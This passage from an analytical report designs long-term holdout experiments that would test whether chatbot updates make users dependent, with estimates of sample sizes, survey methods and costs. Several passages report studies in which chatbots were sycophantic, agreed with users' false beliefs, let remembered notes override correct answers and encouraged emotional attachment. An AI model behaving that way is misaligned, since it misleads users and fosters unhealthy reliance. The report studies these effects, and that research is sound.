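Sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose and then fell. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for generation 2.5 and 1.48 for generation 3.0. Generation 3.0 was clearly better than 2.5 but not significantly different from 2.0, so the improvement only undid the earlier increase.

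OpenAI's updates also changed direction. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and its *Helping people when they need it most* describes the new model as less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) confirms that ChatGPT became less sycophantic with GPT-5, though the chatbot still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality more conversational again. Successive updates may therefore partly cancel out, which would leave a smaller effect for a holdout to detect.

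The tools for measuring drift aren't stable either. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in October 2025 and found the reverse of the pattern of good and bad behavior in another group's results from August. The model may have changed under the same name, or the two groups may have tested it differently. Conlon and Schwardmann scored replies with an Anthropic model, but had to switch to a newer one partway through because Anthropic had retired the first.

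In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of scorer can matter. They had a language model play users who gradually become attached to a chatbot, such as a recently widowed retiree who opens with small talk. In the strongest condition, the simulated users came to see the chatbot as humanlike, grew attached to it and let it make decisions for them. Six of the eight chatbots encouraged this significantly more than in a control conversation.

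Chatbots from the same company behaved alike, which suggests that a company's training choices matter more than the size of the model. Two models scored all 800 conversations. Their rankings were similar overall, but their scores disagreed on 10 of the 24 main comparisons, and in seven of those they showed effects in opposite directions. If scores differ that much for deliberately extreme conversations, a change of 0.1 points per update will be very hard to establish with automatic scores alone.

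### Changes in real conversations

Fixed prompts show how assistants change but leave out the people using them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Bowling with ChatGPT* by asking 300 users to donate their ChatGPT histories, which Europeans can obtain under data protection law. The donations contained about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026.

From mid-2024 to late 2025, the share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike language rose from 30 percent to around 60 percent. Users addressed ChatGPT like a person in 20 to 30 percent of exchanges throughout. The researchers conclude that the assistant changed more than its users did. But they defined humanlike language broadly enough to include first-person pronouns, so "I can help with that" would count as well as "I'm so sorry you're going through this".

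People's use of ChatGPT did change in other ways. The share of participants who treated it as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40 percent in May 2024 to nearly 70 percent by mid-2025, though companionship still made up only 9.1 percent of the average participant's exchanges, up from 5.7 percent. People took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions for what to do next in almost 50 percent of conversations, up from about 11 percent.

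It's hard to tell what caused these changes. ChatGPT may have made more suggestions, or people may have grown more willing to follow them. Conversations also moved from programming toward health and roleplay, and OpenAI added a more natural voice mode. The study included only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so it left out people who tried ChatGPT and gave up.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The share with the potential to disempower people, for instance by distorting their beliefs or making personal decisions for them, rose over time. Part of the increase came from people raising riskier topics, but the share also rose within those topics. The researchers note that people may have become more comfortable asking Claude for advice or being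 vulnerable with it.

A holdout would help show whether the updates caused the change. They couldn't be the cause if the same change appeared among people on a frozen version, but they almost certainly would be if it appeared only among everyone else.

### How many users are attached

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of users in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It looked for signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people.

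OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026 but gave no new figure for attachment. The same share as before would be about 1.35 million users, but OpenAI had changed the model several times, so there is no particular reason to think the share stayed the same.

The true share could be well above or below 0.15 percent. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find most of the worrying conversations. If its system wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 ordinary users, two thirds of the users it flagged would be false alarms. The system also can't detect attachment that people don't reveal in a conversation. Someone who relies on ChatGPT for every decision at work may never write anything that sounds attached. The 0.15 percent figure isn't comparable to the 23 percent of participants who showed the dependency profile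 in the UK trial, because the trial used a far looser definition.

OpenAI also warns that its future estimates may not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools keep changing. If the company reported 0.20 percent next year, the increase might come from a better detector. A holdout avoids this problem because the company can apply the same detector to both groups in the same week.

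OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80 percent compared with the August version. On a set of difficult conversations, clinicians found 42 percent fewer such replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. These figures measure how the model responds to people who already seem attached, so they don't show whether fewer people became attached afterward.

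### When a familiar version disappears

People's reactions to losing a version of a chatbot give more direct evidence of attachment. In February 2023, the companion app Replika suddenly removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less warm. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of both events by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who used 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products.

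In the 30 days after each change, the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent for Replika and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20 percent on the Replika forum and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

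People who post on a forum about a chatbot are probably unusually keen on it, as De Freitas acknowledges. The timing makes it fairly clear that the updates caused the complaints, but the posts don't show how common such feelings were among ordinary users. Some people may also have been angry simply because the new version was worse at what they wanted.

OpenAI relented within days in August 2025 and restored GPT-4o for paying users. When it announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number is probably higher, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries put daily users in the hundreds of millions. Some users tried to build their own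 copies of the model through OpenAI's developer interface.

The 0.1 percent figure is a poor measure of attachment. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, however much they missed it, and some of those who did choose it may just have liked how it wrote. OpenAI could have learned more by retiring the model for different users on randomly chosen dates over a couple of months. It could then have compared people who had just lost GPT-4o with similar people who still had it, and checked whether the distress faded.

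### What companies disclose about long-term testing

No AI company appears to have published a persistent holdout experiment on its assistant's behavior. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was improving how it measured usefulness over the long term, but it didn't describe an experiment. Its best-known published trial, run with MIT, lasted four weeks.

Companies may be running holdouts privately. OpenAI owns Statsig, whose business is running experiments of this kind, and technology companies rarely publish their internal tests. Facebook's no-ads group, for example, had existed for nine years when researchers used it for a survey.

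Even a company that wants to look back over several years may not have the data. *Who's in Charge?* relied on conversations that users had rated because Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time. This limit protects users' privacy, but a company that has one can't decide in the third year of a holdout to score conversations from the first. It has to choose its measures at the start and record the results as it goes.

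## Could a holdout detect growing dependence?

Suppose a service the size of ChatGPT, with about 900 million weekly users, begins a twelve-month holdout in January.

### Three groups and a post-period

The company randomly assigns 11.4 million accounts to three groups.

| Group | Accounts | January to December | Next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1 million | January's version | December's version |
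| Current-version | 10 million | Every update the company ships | December's version |
| One-day pool | 400,000 | January's version, except on one day | December's version |

The frozen group keeps the model, system prompt and features it had in January, except for urgent security and safety fixes, which everyone gets at the same time. The current-version group takes no part in other tests, so nobody in it receives a version that the company later rejects.

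The one-day group works much as it did at Google. On ten days in each quarter, the company picks 10,000 people from the one-day pool and gives them the current version for that day only. By the end of the year it has picked everyone in the pool once, so no one has had time to get used to the current version.

The company assigns people who sign up during the year to groups in the same proportions, but it analyzes them separately. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) examined six months of conversations by about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. As a group, users moved toward longer conversations and more complex tasks. Individual users changed only about a third as much, and most of the trend came from newcomers who used the chatbot differently from the start. Without random assignment, a company could easily mistake such a shift for user learning. Most people's habits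 barely changed in six months, which is also a reason to expect small effects.

### Separating assistant drift from user learning

Suppose the company counts how often people ask the assistant to make a personal decision for them. One day in December, it finds 10 such requests per 100 people in the frozen group, 11 in the one-day group and 13 in the current-version group. The total difference has two parts:

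13 − 10 = (11 − 10) + (13 − 11).

The frozen and one-day groups have the same history and differ only in the version they use that day, so the difference of 1 between them is the immediate effect of a year of assistant drift. The one-day and current-version groups use the same version that day but have different histories, so the difference of 2 between them is due to user learning.

Anyone who doesn't open the assistant that day counts as zero, as listeners who had left did at Pandora.

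The one-day group can't be used for questionnaires, because people who have had the new version for less than a day can't say how dependent they have become on it. The company needs the post-period instead, when everyone has the same version. Suppose the current-version group's dependence score is 0.06 SD higher than the holdout group's in December, and the gap falls to 0.04 SD soon after everyone gets December's version. Then a third of the original gap came from how the assistant was behaving at the time, and the rest came from lasting changes in the users.

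The company has to measure this quickly, because the former frozen group is now adapting to the new version. If habits form with a time constant, s, of 20 weeks, about a third of the remaining gap will close in eight weeks, but only 14 percent will close in three. A questionnaire in the third week would measure most of the gap and avoid the first few days, when the new version is still a novelty.

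The company could also move a small random part of the current-version group back to January's version to test whether a rollback would undo the harm. The reaction to losing GPT-4o suggests that the switch would upset some people, so the company would have to wait for their distress to fade.

### Choosing what to measure

Return rates are the easiest outcome to collect, because the company has them for everyone, including people who ignore surveys. They show whether the groups are losing users at different rates, but they can't be used to distinguish dependent users from satisfied ones.

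Questionnaires match the definition of dependence more closely. Each quarter, the company could ask a different random sample about pleasure, benefit, distress at losing the assistant, and reliance. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, and whether they acted on its advice or used its information. Reliance was higher among people who discussed emotional topics than among those who debated politics. This gap grew from 7 to 10 points out of 100 in three weeks, so the measure can detect gradual change.

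People may not recognize their own dependence, and existing scales may not capture what they mean by it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that current measures of AI dependence didn't match participants' own reports of feeling dependent. Some who felt dependent used chatbots to improve their abilities, which many people would consider a healthy use. A company could add a direct question ("Do you feel dependent on the chatbot?") and interview a few hundred people whose answers conflict with their scores on the existing scales.

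Measuring how much time users spend with other people would show whether the assistant is displacing human contact. Zhao and colleagues asked participants on most days how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socializing. A company could ask the same questions for a week each quarter. These questions would miss dependence that doesn't affect a person's social life, such as a lawyer's growing inability to draft a letter by herself.

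The company could also ask people whom they would turn to with a personal problem. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used this question in a 28-day trial of ChatGPT and found that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. But people's preferences may not match their behavior, and their reports of their behavior can be wrong too. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI for a fortnight reported spending 0.43 SD less time on it than the control group did, but the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The company should therefore use its own logs wherever it can.

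The most direct test of need is a short break. In the final quarter, the company could offer a random sample from each group money to go without the assistant for three days. It would vary the amount at random and record who accepts, who resumes use early, how people feel, and how quickly they return after the break. The most dependent people will often refuse, so the company has to count refusals as results rather than study only the people who took the break.

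It is also hard to tell from a refused break whether someone needs the chatbot or just values it, because a translator with a deadline will refuse too. Asking people why they refused, and what they missed during the break, would help. Compliance is also a problem, because a company that blocks its own chatbot can't stop people from using a competitor's. Of the people who finished the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 92 percent managed their one day without AI, but only 81 percent managed the full two weeks.

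### How many people it would take

Detecting a difference of d standard deviations (SD) on a questionnaire takes 16/d² completed answers per group when the two groups are equal in size. A difference of 0.02 SD therefore takes 40,000 per group. If the current-version group gives ten times as many answers as the frozen group, the frozen group needs about 22,000.

The design can manage this if people are willing to answer. Suppose the company invites a quarter of each group every three months and one person in ten responds. It gets 25,000 answers from the frozen group and 250,000 from the current-version group, for a minimum detectable effect of

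2.8 × √(1/25,000 + 1/250,000) ≈ 0.019 SD.

Facebook's survey about ads got fewer than six usable answers per thousand invitations. At that rate, inviting the entire frozen group would yield about 5,500 answers, and the minimum detectable effect would be 0.04 standard deviations.

Surveying the same people before and after would help. If people's January and December scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score removes about half of the variation between people (0.7² = 0.49). The company then needs only about half as many respondents, provided that people are willing to fill in the questionnaire twice, a year apart.

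Rare conditions take far more people. By OpenAI's estimate, about 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Suppose a year of updates raises this share by a tenth, to 0.165 percent. If the comparison group is so large that it adds almost no uncertainty, the number of held-out users needed is

n = 2.8² × p(1 − p) / (difference)² = 7.84 × 0.0015 × 0.9985 / 0.00015² ≈ 520,000.

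About 780 of those 520,000 people would show signs of attachment. With the current version, the number would be about 858. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about 28 (the square root of 780), so the extra 78 people amount to 2.8 standard errors.

| Effect | Two equal groups | Held-out users against a much larger group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 SD on a questionnaire | 40,000 answers each | 20,000 answers |
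| 0.002 SD on a questionnaire | 4 million answers each | 2 million answers |
| 10% relative rise from 0.15% | 1.1 million users each | 520,000 users |
| 1% relative rise from 0.15% | 105 million users each | 52 million users |

Detecting an effect one tenth as large requires about a hundred times as many people. Detecting the smallest effects is therefore infeasible even for ChatGPT, since it would require 52 million people, nearly 6 percent of its weekly users.

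False alarms also increase the number of held-out users needed. If two thirds of the flagged users aren't really attached, a 10 percent rise in true cases is only a 3.3 percent rise in flagged users. Detecting that takes nine times as many held-out users, or about 4.7 million. A stricter detector could therefore be better for this purpose, even if it misses some true cases. The company could also count everyone flagged at any point in a quarter instead of in a single week. If that quadruples the flagged share, to 0.6 percent, detecting a 10 percent rise takes about 130,000 held-out users instead of 520,000.

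### When the new version is simply better

By December, the current-version group has a more capable assistant than the frozen group. If its members use the assistant more and would miss it more, the reason may be dependence or just a better product. This ambiguity is probably the most serious objection to freezing the whole model.

It would be easier to detect dependence by measuring how much people benefit from an assistant as well as how much they would miss it. If they would miss it more but get no more out of it, that looks like dependence, whereas there is little cause for alarm if it also solves more of their problems. Cases where both rise will still be open to argument, because there is no exact way to weigh distress against benefit.

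A more elaborate solution is to add a fourth group, the tone group, whose million users get each new model with January's tone and personality. Comparing this group with the current-version group shows the effect of the new personality at roughly equal capability, and comparing it with the frozen group shows the effect of everything else.

Retraining can change a model's tone without much affecting its general abilities. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, retrained five models on about 3,700 pairs of messages, with the replies rewritten to sound warmer. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model did worse on the knowledge test.

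But the warmer models' error rate on factual and medical questions was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user's message expressed sadness. They were also more likely to agree with false beliefs. When the researchers trained two of the models to be colder, error rates rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell. The journal version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, words the conclusion more cautiously.

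A tone group would therefore differ from the current-version group in more than tone. If the assistant had become warmer during the year, people given January's tone might also get more accurate answers, especially when they were sad. The company can't fully prevent this difference in accuracy, but it can measure it by asking both versions the same factual questions, with and without emotional messages.

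Setting the old tone with a system prompt would be simpler than retraining each new model, but prompts had weaker and less consistent effects in the same study. Users may also be able to override a prompted style during a conversation, which is one reason Kirk and colleagues chose a steering vector instead.

Holding back only the tone also misses the dependence that capability can cause. Someone may stop writing her own emails because the assistant has become so good at it. The tone group would have the same capable model as the current-version group, so comparing the two would not detect this. A company worried about emotional attachment should prioritize the tone group, while one worried about lost skills needs the frozen group. Ideally, a company would run both.

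Neither group shows which of the year's updates caused a difference. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for long holdouts in general. The new version keeps changing, so the result reflects the combined effect of all the changes, including how they interact. Starting another frozen group each quarter would narrow down the cause. If people frozen in April became more dependent than people frozen in January, the company would look first at the updates from January to March.

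### Memory changes a frozen assistant

Even the frozen assistant's behavior will change over the year, because it keeps collecting memories of each user. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested how memory affects an otherwise unchanged model. They simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, and later asked the model a related question. They counted how often it switched from a correct answer to the one the user's mistake implied.

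On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7 percent of the time when it could see the whole earlier conversation. With a commercial memory system that stored only short notes, the rate was 41.2 percent. The notes tended to record what the user believed and leave out the assistant's objections. On science and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1 to 3.5 percent. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by including the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes or by storing a summary.

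Those conversations were artificial, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found something similar using two weeks of real conversations from 38 students in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Giving a model a memory profile of the user made its personal advice more agreeable by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalized replies contained more emotional validation but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of a situation.

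It's less clear that memory affects the people using the assistant. Participants in the UK trial noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 with the feature and 33 without it, but the feature made little difference to how attached they became. Four weeks may be too short to show what several years of memories would do.

If memory makes people more dependent, the basic design could miss it, because the chatbot accumulates memories in both main groups and comparing the groups cancels out any effect they share. The company can solve this by randomly turning memory off for some people in each group. After a year, comparing people with and without memory would show its effect on dependence, and comparing that effect across the two versions would show whether updates had made it stronger.

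Memory also biases the one-day comparison. In the personal-decisions example, the current-version group made 13 requests per 100 people and the one-day group made 11. Both groups had the same software that day, but the current-version group's assistant had a year of notes from the new memory system, while the one-day group's had notes from the old one. The difference of 2 therefore includes the effect of the different notes as well as what the users had learned.

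Munro and colleagues proved this point in general in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (2023), and proposed designs that deliberately vary the personalization. A chatbot company could hide some people's stored memories from the chatbot for the day, in both groups. If the numbers of requests from those people then came to 12.0 and 10.8, user learning would account for 1.2 of the original difference, and personalization for the other 0.8.

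This works only if losing the assistant's memory affects both groups equally. People whose assistant has built up detailed notes on them over a year may be more disturbed when those notes suddenly disappear, and may stop using the assistant for the day. Hiding only the notes made since January would make the change less obvious.

### Rival chatbots, other people and dropouts

A company controls which version of its own assistant people get, but many of those people also use other companies' assistants. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports the share of US adults who ever use each of seven chatbots, including 44 percent for ChatGPT and 24 percent for Gemini. The seven shares add up to 116 percent. Since only about half of adults use any chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*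 (2026), the average chatbot user uses more than two.

Many people pay for more than one AI service. YipitData's *37.8% of Google Paid AI Subscribers Also Paid a Rival* (2026) is based on the receipts of 17,130 Americans who subscribed to one of Google's AI plans in the first half of the year.

If people in the frozen group have a quarter of their conversations with a rival assistant that has changed in the same way as the company's own, their exposure to the new behavior is only 75 percent lower than the current-version group's. A true effect of 0.06 SD then appears as a difference of 0.045 SD between the groups, and detecting it takes about 1.8 times as many people.

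The frozen group might also use rivals more as its assistant falls behind. Apptopia (2026), which tracks app use, found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In the other pairs of apps it examined, people spent more time in their original app after trying a new one. These comparisons weren't randomized, but they show that a company can't predict from its own logs how much someone uses AI overall. A frozen user who moves to a rival looks less dependent in those logs, even if their dependence hasn't changed. The questionnaires should therefore ask about all chatbots, and a smaller group of volunteers could share data on which apps they use.

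People also affect each other. If a man spends his evenings talking to the current version, his wife may become lonelier even though she is in the frozen group. The comparison would then understate the harm, because some of it falls on the frozen group too. Hohnhold and colleagues describe a similar limitation at Google, where experiments that assign users can't capture the effects on advertisers.

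Assigning whole households or towns to the same version would reduce this problem, but at a price. If each cluster contains m users and a fraction ρ (rho) of the variation in scores lies between clusters, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For couples with ρ = 0.2, the company needs 1.2 times as many people. For towns with 10,000 users each, it needs 11 times as many even if ρ is only 0.001. Grouping users by household seems worth the trouble, but grouping them by town probably isn't unless the company is mainly interested in social effects.

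Dropout will probably differ between the groups, because an outdated assistant gives people a reason to leave. For the questionnaires, the company has to contact people who have left and the much larger number who ignored the survey.

It can't pursue all of them, but it could pick a random sample and pay them well to answer. Suppose 90 percent of people ignore the first invitation, and the company gets answers from 2,000 of them in each group. The minimum detectable effect for the full groups, including those people, is then about

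2.8 × 0.9 × √(2/2,000) ≈ 0.08 SD.

Following up with people who ignored the survey would expose a large distortion, but detecting one of 0.02 standard deviations would take about 32,000 answers per group from those people. A company that claims to have found or ruled out a very small effect is therefore relying partly on an assumption about people who never answered.

### A baseline that already fosters dependence

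A holdout measures the effect of updates made after the company froze the old version. If the frozen January version was already making people dependent, both groups could become 0.10 SD more dependent over the year, with no difference between them. The company might then truthfully announce that its updates had done no harm, even though many users were worse off.

This concern is realistic because the typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the level of friendliness that produced the most attachment in the UK trial. Freezing an older version would help a little, but the company may no longer be able to run one, and an older version isn't necessarily safer. GPT-4o, for example, was more sycophantic than its successor.

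A better reference would be a version designed to discourage dependence. The company could give some users a current model that has a cooler manner, offers to continue less often, and more often suggests asking someone else. If these users ended the year less dependent than the frozen group, the company would know that January's version contributed to dependence. People in the UK trial grew fonder of the colder versions over the month, so a cooler model might not drive many users away.

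To measure how the assistant affects people compared with having no assistant, the company needs longer breaks, like the two weeks in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, because comparing versions of the assistant can't measure this. Detecting a 0.10 SD reduction in loneliness from a break would take about 1,600 people with a break and 1,600 without.

The company would need many more people to find out whether the updates had increased the effect of a break. It would have to compare the effect of a break in the frozen group with the effect in the current-version group. To detect a difference of 0.05 SD between these effects, it would need about 12,500 people in each of four groups, or 50,000 in total. Even then, a two-week break can't restore skills or friendships that someone lost over several years.

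### Harm to a small group

Suppose the year's updates make 1 percent of users one standard deviation (SD) more dependent and leave everyone else unchanged. With 900 million users, that is 9 million people, but the average dependence score rises by only 0.01 SD. Detecting that rise takes 160,000 answers per group.

Detecting the effect is much easier if the company can predict who is at risk. Suppose all the affected people belong to a tenth of users whom the company can identify in January. The average effect in that tenth is then 0.1 SD, and 1,600 answers per group are enough to detect it.

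One way to identify users at risk of dependence is by their current habits. Before the UK trial began, 4 percent of participants were already using AI every day for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. If the same share applies here, the frozen group contains 40,000 such people. If one in ten of them responds, and the current-version group provides ten times as many responses, the company could detect an effect of about 0.05 SD among these users. Early activity could also help identify them, since Hicke and Tomlinson found that future heavy users of Copilot already behaved differently in their first conversations.

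The company has to define these subgroups using information from before the holdout. If it chose December's heaviest users instead, the new version might have affected who was in that group. It also shouldn't test too many subgroups. Among 20 with no real effect, one will typically look significant at the 5 percent level, so the company needs to confirm any surprising result in a fresh sample.

The company could also count people above a high cutoff, but whether this works depends on where the affected people start. With bell-curve scores and a cutoff 2 SD above average, the company needs about 194,000 answers per group if the affected 1 percent are typical users, because most of them won't reach the cutoff even after rising by 1 SD. It needs about 4,200 per group if they all start between 1 and 2 SD above average, because the same rise takes all of them past the cutoff.

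### What the design would catch, and when

The table shows how much the frozen and current-version groups would differ after each quarter in three cases, assuming one update a month.

| Difference in dependence (SD) | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each update adds 0.005 SD at once | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.060 |
| Each update adds 0.005 SD gradually (s = 20 weeks) | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.041 |
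| Selection for retention adds 0.0023 SD a month at once | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.028 |

Checking the results four times raises the chance of a false alarm. If the company compensates with a stricter threshold at each check, its minimum detectable effect rises from 0.019 to about 0.022 SD. The company would then probably detect the first kind of drift after six months, the second after nine and the third after a year. All three estimates assume that one invited person in ten answers and that those who don't answer aren't very different from those who do.

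Changes in behavior should show up sooner. With 100,000 one-day users each quarter, the company could detect user learning of about 0.009 SD in a behavior it logs for everyone, such as messages or requests for decisions. An increase in visible signs of attachment would take longer to detect. If each update raised the share of attached users by 1 percent of its previous value, the share would rise by about 13 percent in total after a year. The company could detect that rise with a frozen group of a million users if most of them stayed and the detector made few mistakes.

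The design would probably miss dependence that takes several years to develop. If s is two years, user learning reaches only 39 percent of its final size in twelve months. The direction of an effect can also change over time. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook holdout whose members got a feed without some of the usual quality controls, such as those against clickbait. These users were more active than everyone else after a month but less active after two years. A company that found a small effect after a year would therefore have good reason to keep the holdout going.

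A holdout would also miss changes that reach both groups, whether through rival chatbots, friends and family, or a general expectation that emails are written with a machine's help. If everyone else in an office stops writing their own reports, an employee who still has January's assistant will probably stop too.

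## What a chatbot holdout would cost

*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* explains that companies tend to avoid year-long experiments because they tie up many users and can delay new versions of the product. A chatbot company would also have to keep an old model running. Even so, at ChatGPT's size, holding out 0.1 percent of users might cost only around $14 million a year, more than half of it for staff.

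### Lost revenue

The cost to the company has four parts:

cost = lost revenue + S + E + P.

S is the extra cost of serving held-out users the old version instead of the new one. E is the cost of staff and engineering, and P covers surveys and payments to participants. Held-out users also lose B, the value of the improvements they don't get, which doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

Suppose updates raise revenue per user by a fraction g each month. Held-out users then fall further behind every month. The gap is gT after T months, and it averages gT/2 over the whole period, so

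lost revenue = f × R × (T/12) × gT/2,

where f is the share of users held out and R is the company's annual revenue.

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers in early December, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at roughly $50 billion at the end of November. Annualized revenue is usually a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year, but OpenAI wouldn't say how it calculates its own. The figure also covers the whole company, so using it for ChatGPT alone would overstate the cost of a holdout.

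OpenAI publishes nothing that would reveal g, so this estimate assumes 1 percent a month. A 0.1 percent holdout contains 1.2 million people, close to the 1.4 million in the frozen group and one-day pool of the design above. The people in the holdout would normally bring in $50 million a year. The gap grows to 12 percent by December and averages 6 percent over the year, so the company would lose $3 million, or 0.006 percent of its revenue.

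| Share held out | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3 million | $12 million | $27 million |
| 1% | $30 million | $120 million | $270 million |
| 5% | $150 million | $600 million | $1.35 billion |

Doubling the length of the holdout quadruples the loss, because there are twice as many months and the average gap is twice as large. The table does not include compounding, which would add about 8 percent to the two-year figures.

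Counting subscribers gives a similar answer. About one weekly user in twelve pays, so the 0.1 percent holdout would include around 100,000 subscribers. If a tenth of them, each paying $20 a month, canceled in frustration halfway through the year, the company would lose $1.2 million.

A holdout could also raise revenue. If a year's updates made the assistant less popular, the held-out users would bring in more money per person than everyone else, which would presumably be useful for the company to know. Forlini writes that OpenAI's annualized revenue had barely moved in two months, partly because people didn't like GPT-6.2.

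### Running last January's assistant

AI companies say little about what it costs to keep old models available. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models the company serves, but calls storing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, a "small and low-cost first step". *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes an exception to Anthropic's usual practice: the company retired that model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without promising to do the same for others. Neither document gives a price. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a commentary on the policy, agrees that the cost is real and that keeping every model fully available would be impractical, whereas a holdout needs only one model.

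Some models are also much more expensive to run than others. Techzine quotes Sam Altman as saying that GPT-4.5 needs "a lot of GPUs" (the chips that run AI models). In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 and o3 from ChatGPT and said this would help it serve its newer models better.

GPT-4o may be the best evidence that a small holdout is affordable. Until February 2026, OpenAI kept it running for the 0.1 percent of users who still chose it each day, roughly the share in this example. OpenAI said it stopped because retiring models lets it "focus on improving the models most people use today", which suggests it was shorter of attention than of money.

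A rough calculation points the same way. If 1.2 million people each send 20 messages a week, the frozen version has to answer about 40 messages a second. Suppose it runs on eight servers with eight chips each, at $3 per chip per hour:

64 × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $1.7 million a year.

A small set of servers needs spare capacity for its own busy hours and breakdowns, so much of it sits idle at night. The main system is large enough to share spare capacity across many more users, and might serve the same people with a third of the capacity, worth about $0.6 million. The extra cost, S, is then $1.1 million. It could be lower if OpenAI already runs the model for developers. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the models removed from ChatGPT remain available through its API.

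The frozen group needs January's system prompt, tools and memory as well as the January model, and newer software may not work with them. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI dropped canvas, ChatGPT's separate window for writing and coding, from its GPT-5.5 models. Paying users could still open it with older models for a limited time. If the frozen version included canvas, engineers would have to maintain it all year for a tiny fraction of users.

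*Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments*, by Goetz-Weiss and Cai, mentions a similar burden in ordinary software, where a company has to keep the switches for finished experiments working until the holdout ends. At October's rate, ChatGPT would get about 230 announced changes a year. If checking each one against the frozen version took an engineer two days, the checks alone would occupy two engineers full time.

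Keeping the old model secure is harder. A filter that screens messages before they reach the model can protect both versions. But if the fix requires retraining, engineers have to retrain January's model separately, which means it is no longer quite the same model. Moving it to different chips or compressing it to save money can also slightly change its answers. Rerunning January's test questions after each change would at least reveal large shifts.

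We assume all this work takes 15 engineers, researchers and privacy staff at $500,000 each, including overheads, which makes E $7.5 million. This is the least certain number in the budget, and it hardly depends on how many people are in the holdout.

### Surveys and paid breaks

The design above collects 275,000 questionnaires a quarter, 250,000 from the current-version group and 25,000 from the frozen group. At $2 each, they would cost $2.2 million a year. Collecting only 50,000 a quarter from the current-version group would cut the annual cost to $600,000 and raise the minimum detectable effect only from 0.019 to 0.022 SD.

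People who ignore the first invitation will want more money. At $50 each, getting answers from 2,000 of them in each group would cost $200,000. Getting answers from 32,000 per group, enough to check for a distortion of 0.02 SD, would cost $3.2 million. That may be worth paying if the final result is very small, though some people won't answer at any price.

In the Stanford trial in which people gave up AI, Zhao and colleagues paid $22.25 to each participant who completed all the surveys, including eleven short daily ones. Paying 10,000 people the same amount to report how much time they spend with others would cost about $220,000.

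The trial also provides a price for breaks: $40 a week, which came to $80 for the full two weeks and $5.71 for the control group's single day. About a fifth of participants dropped out, so a company that needs 1,600 people in each group should recruit 2,000. The bill is

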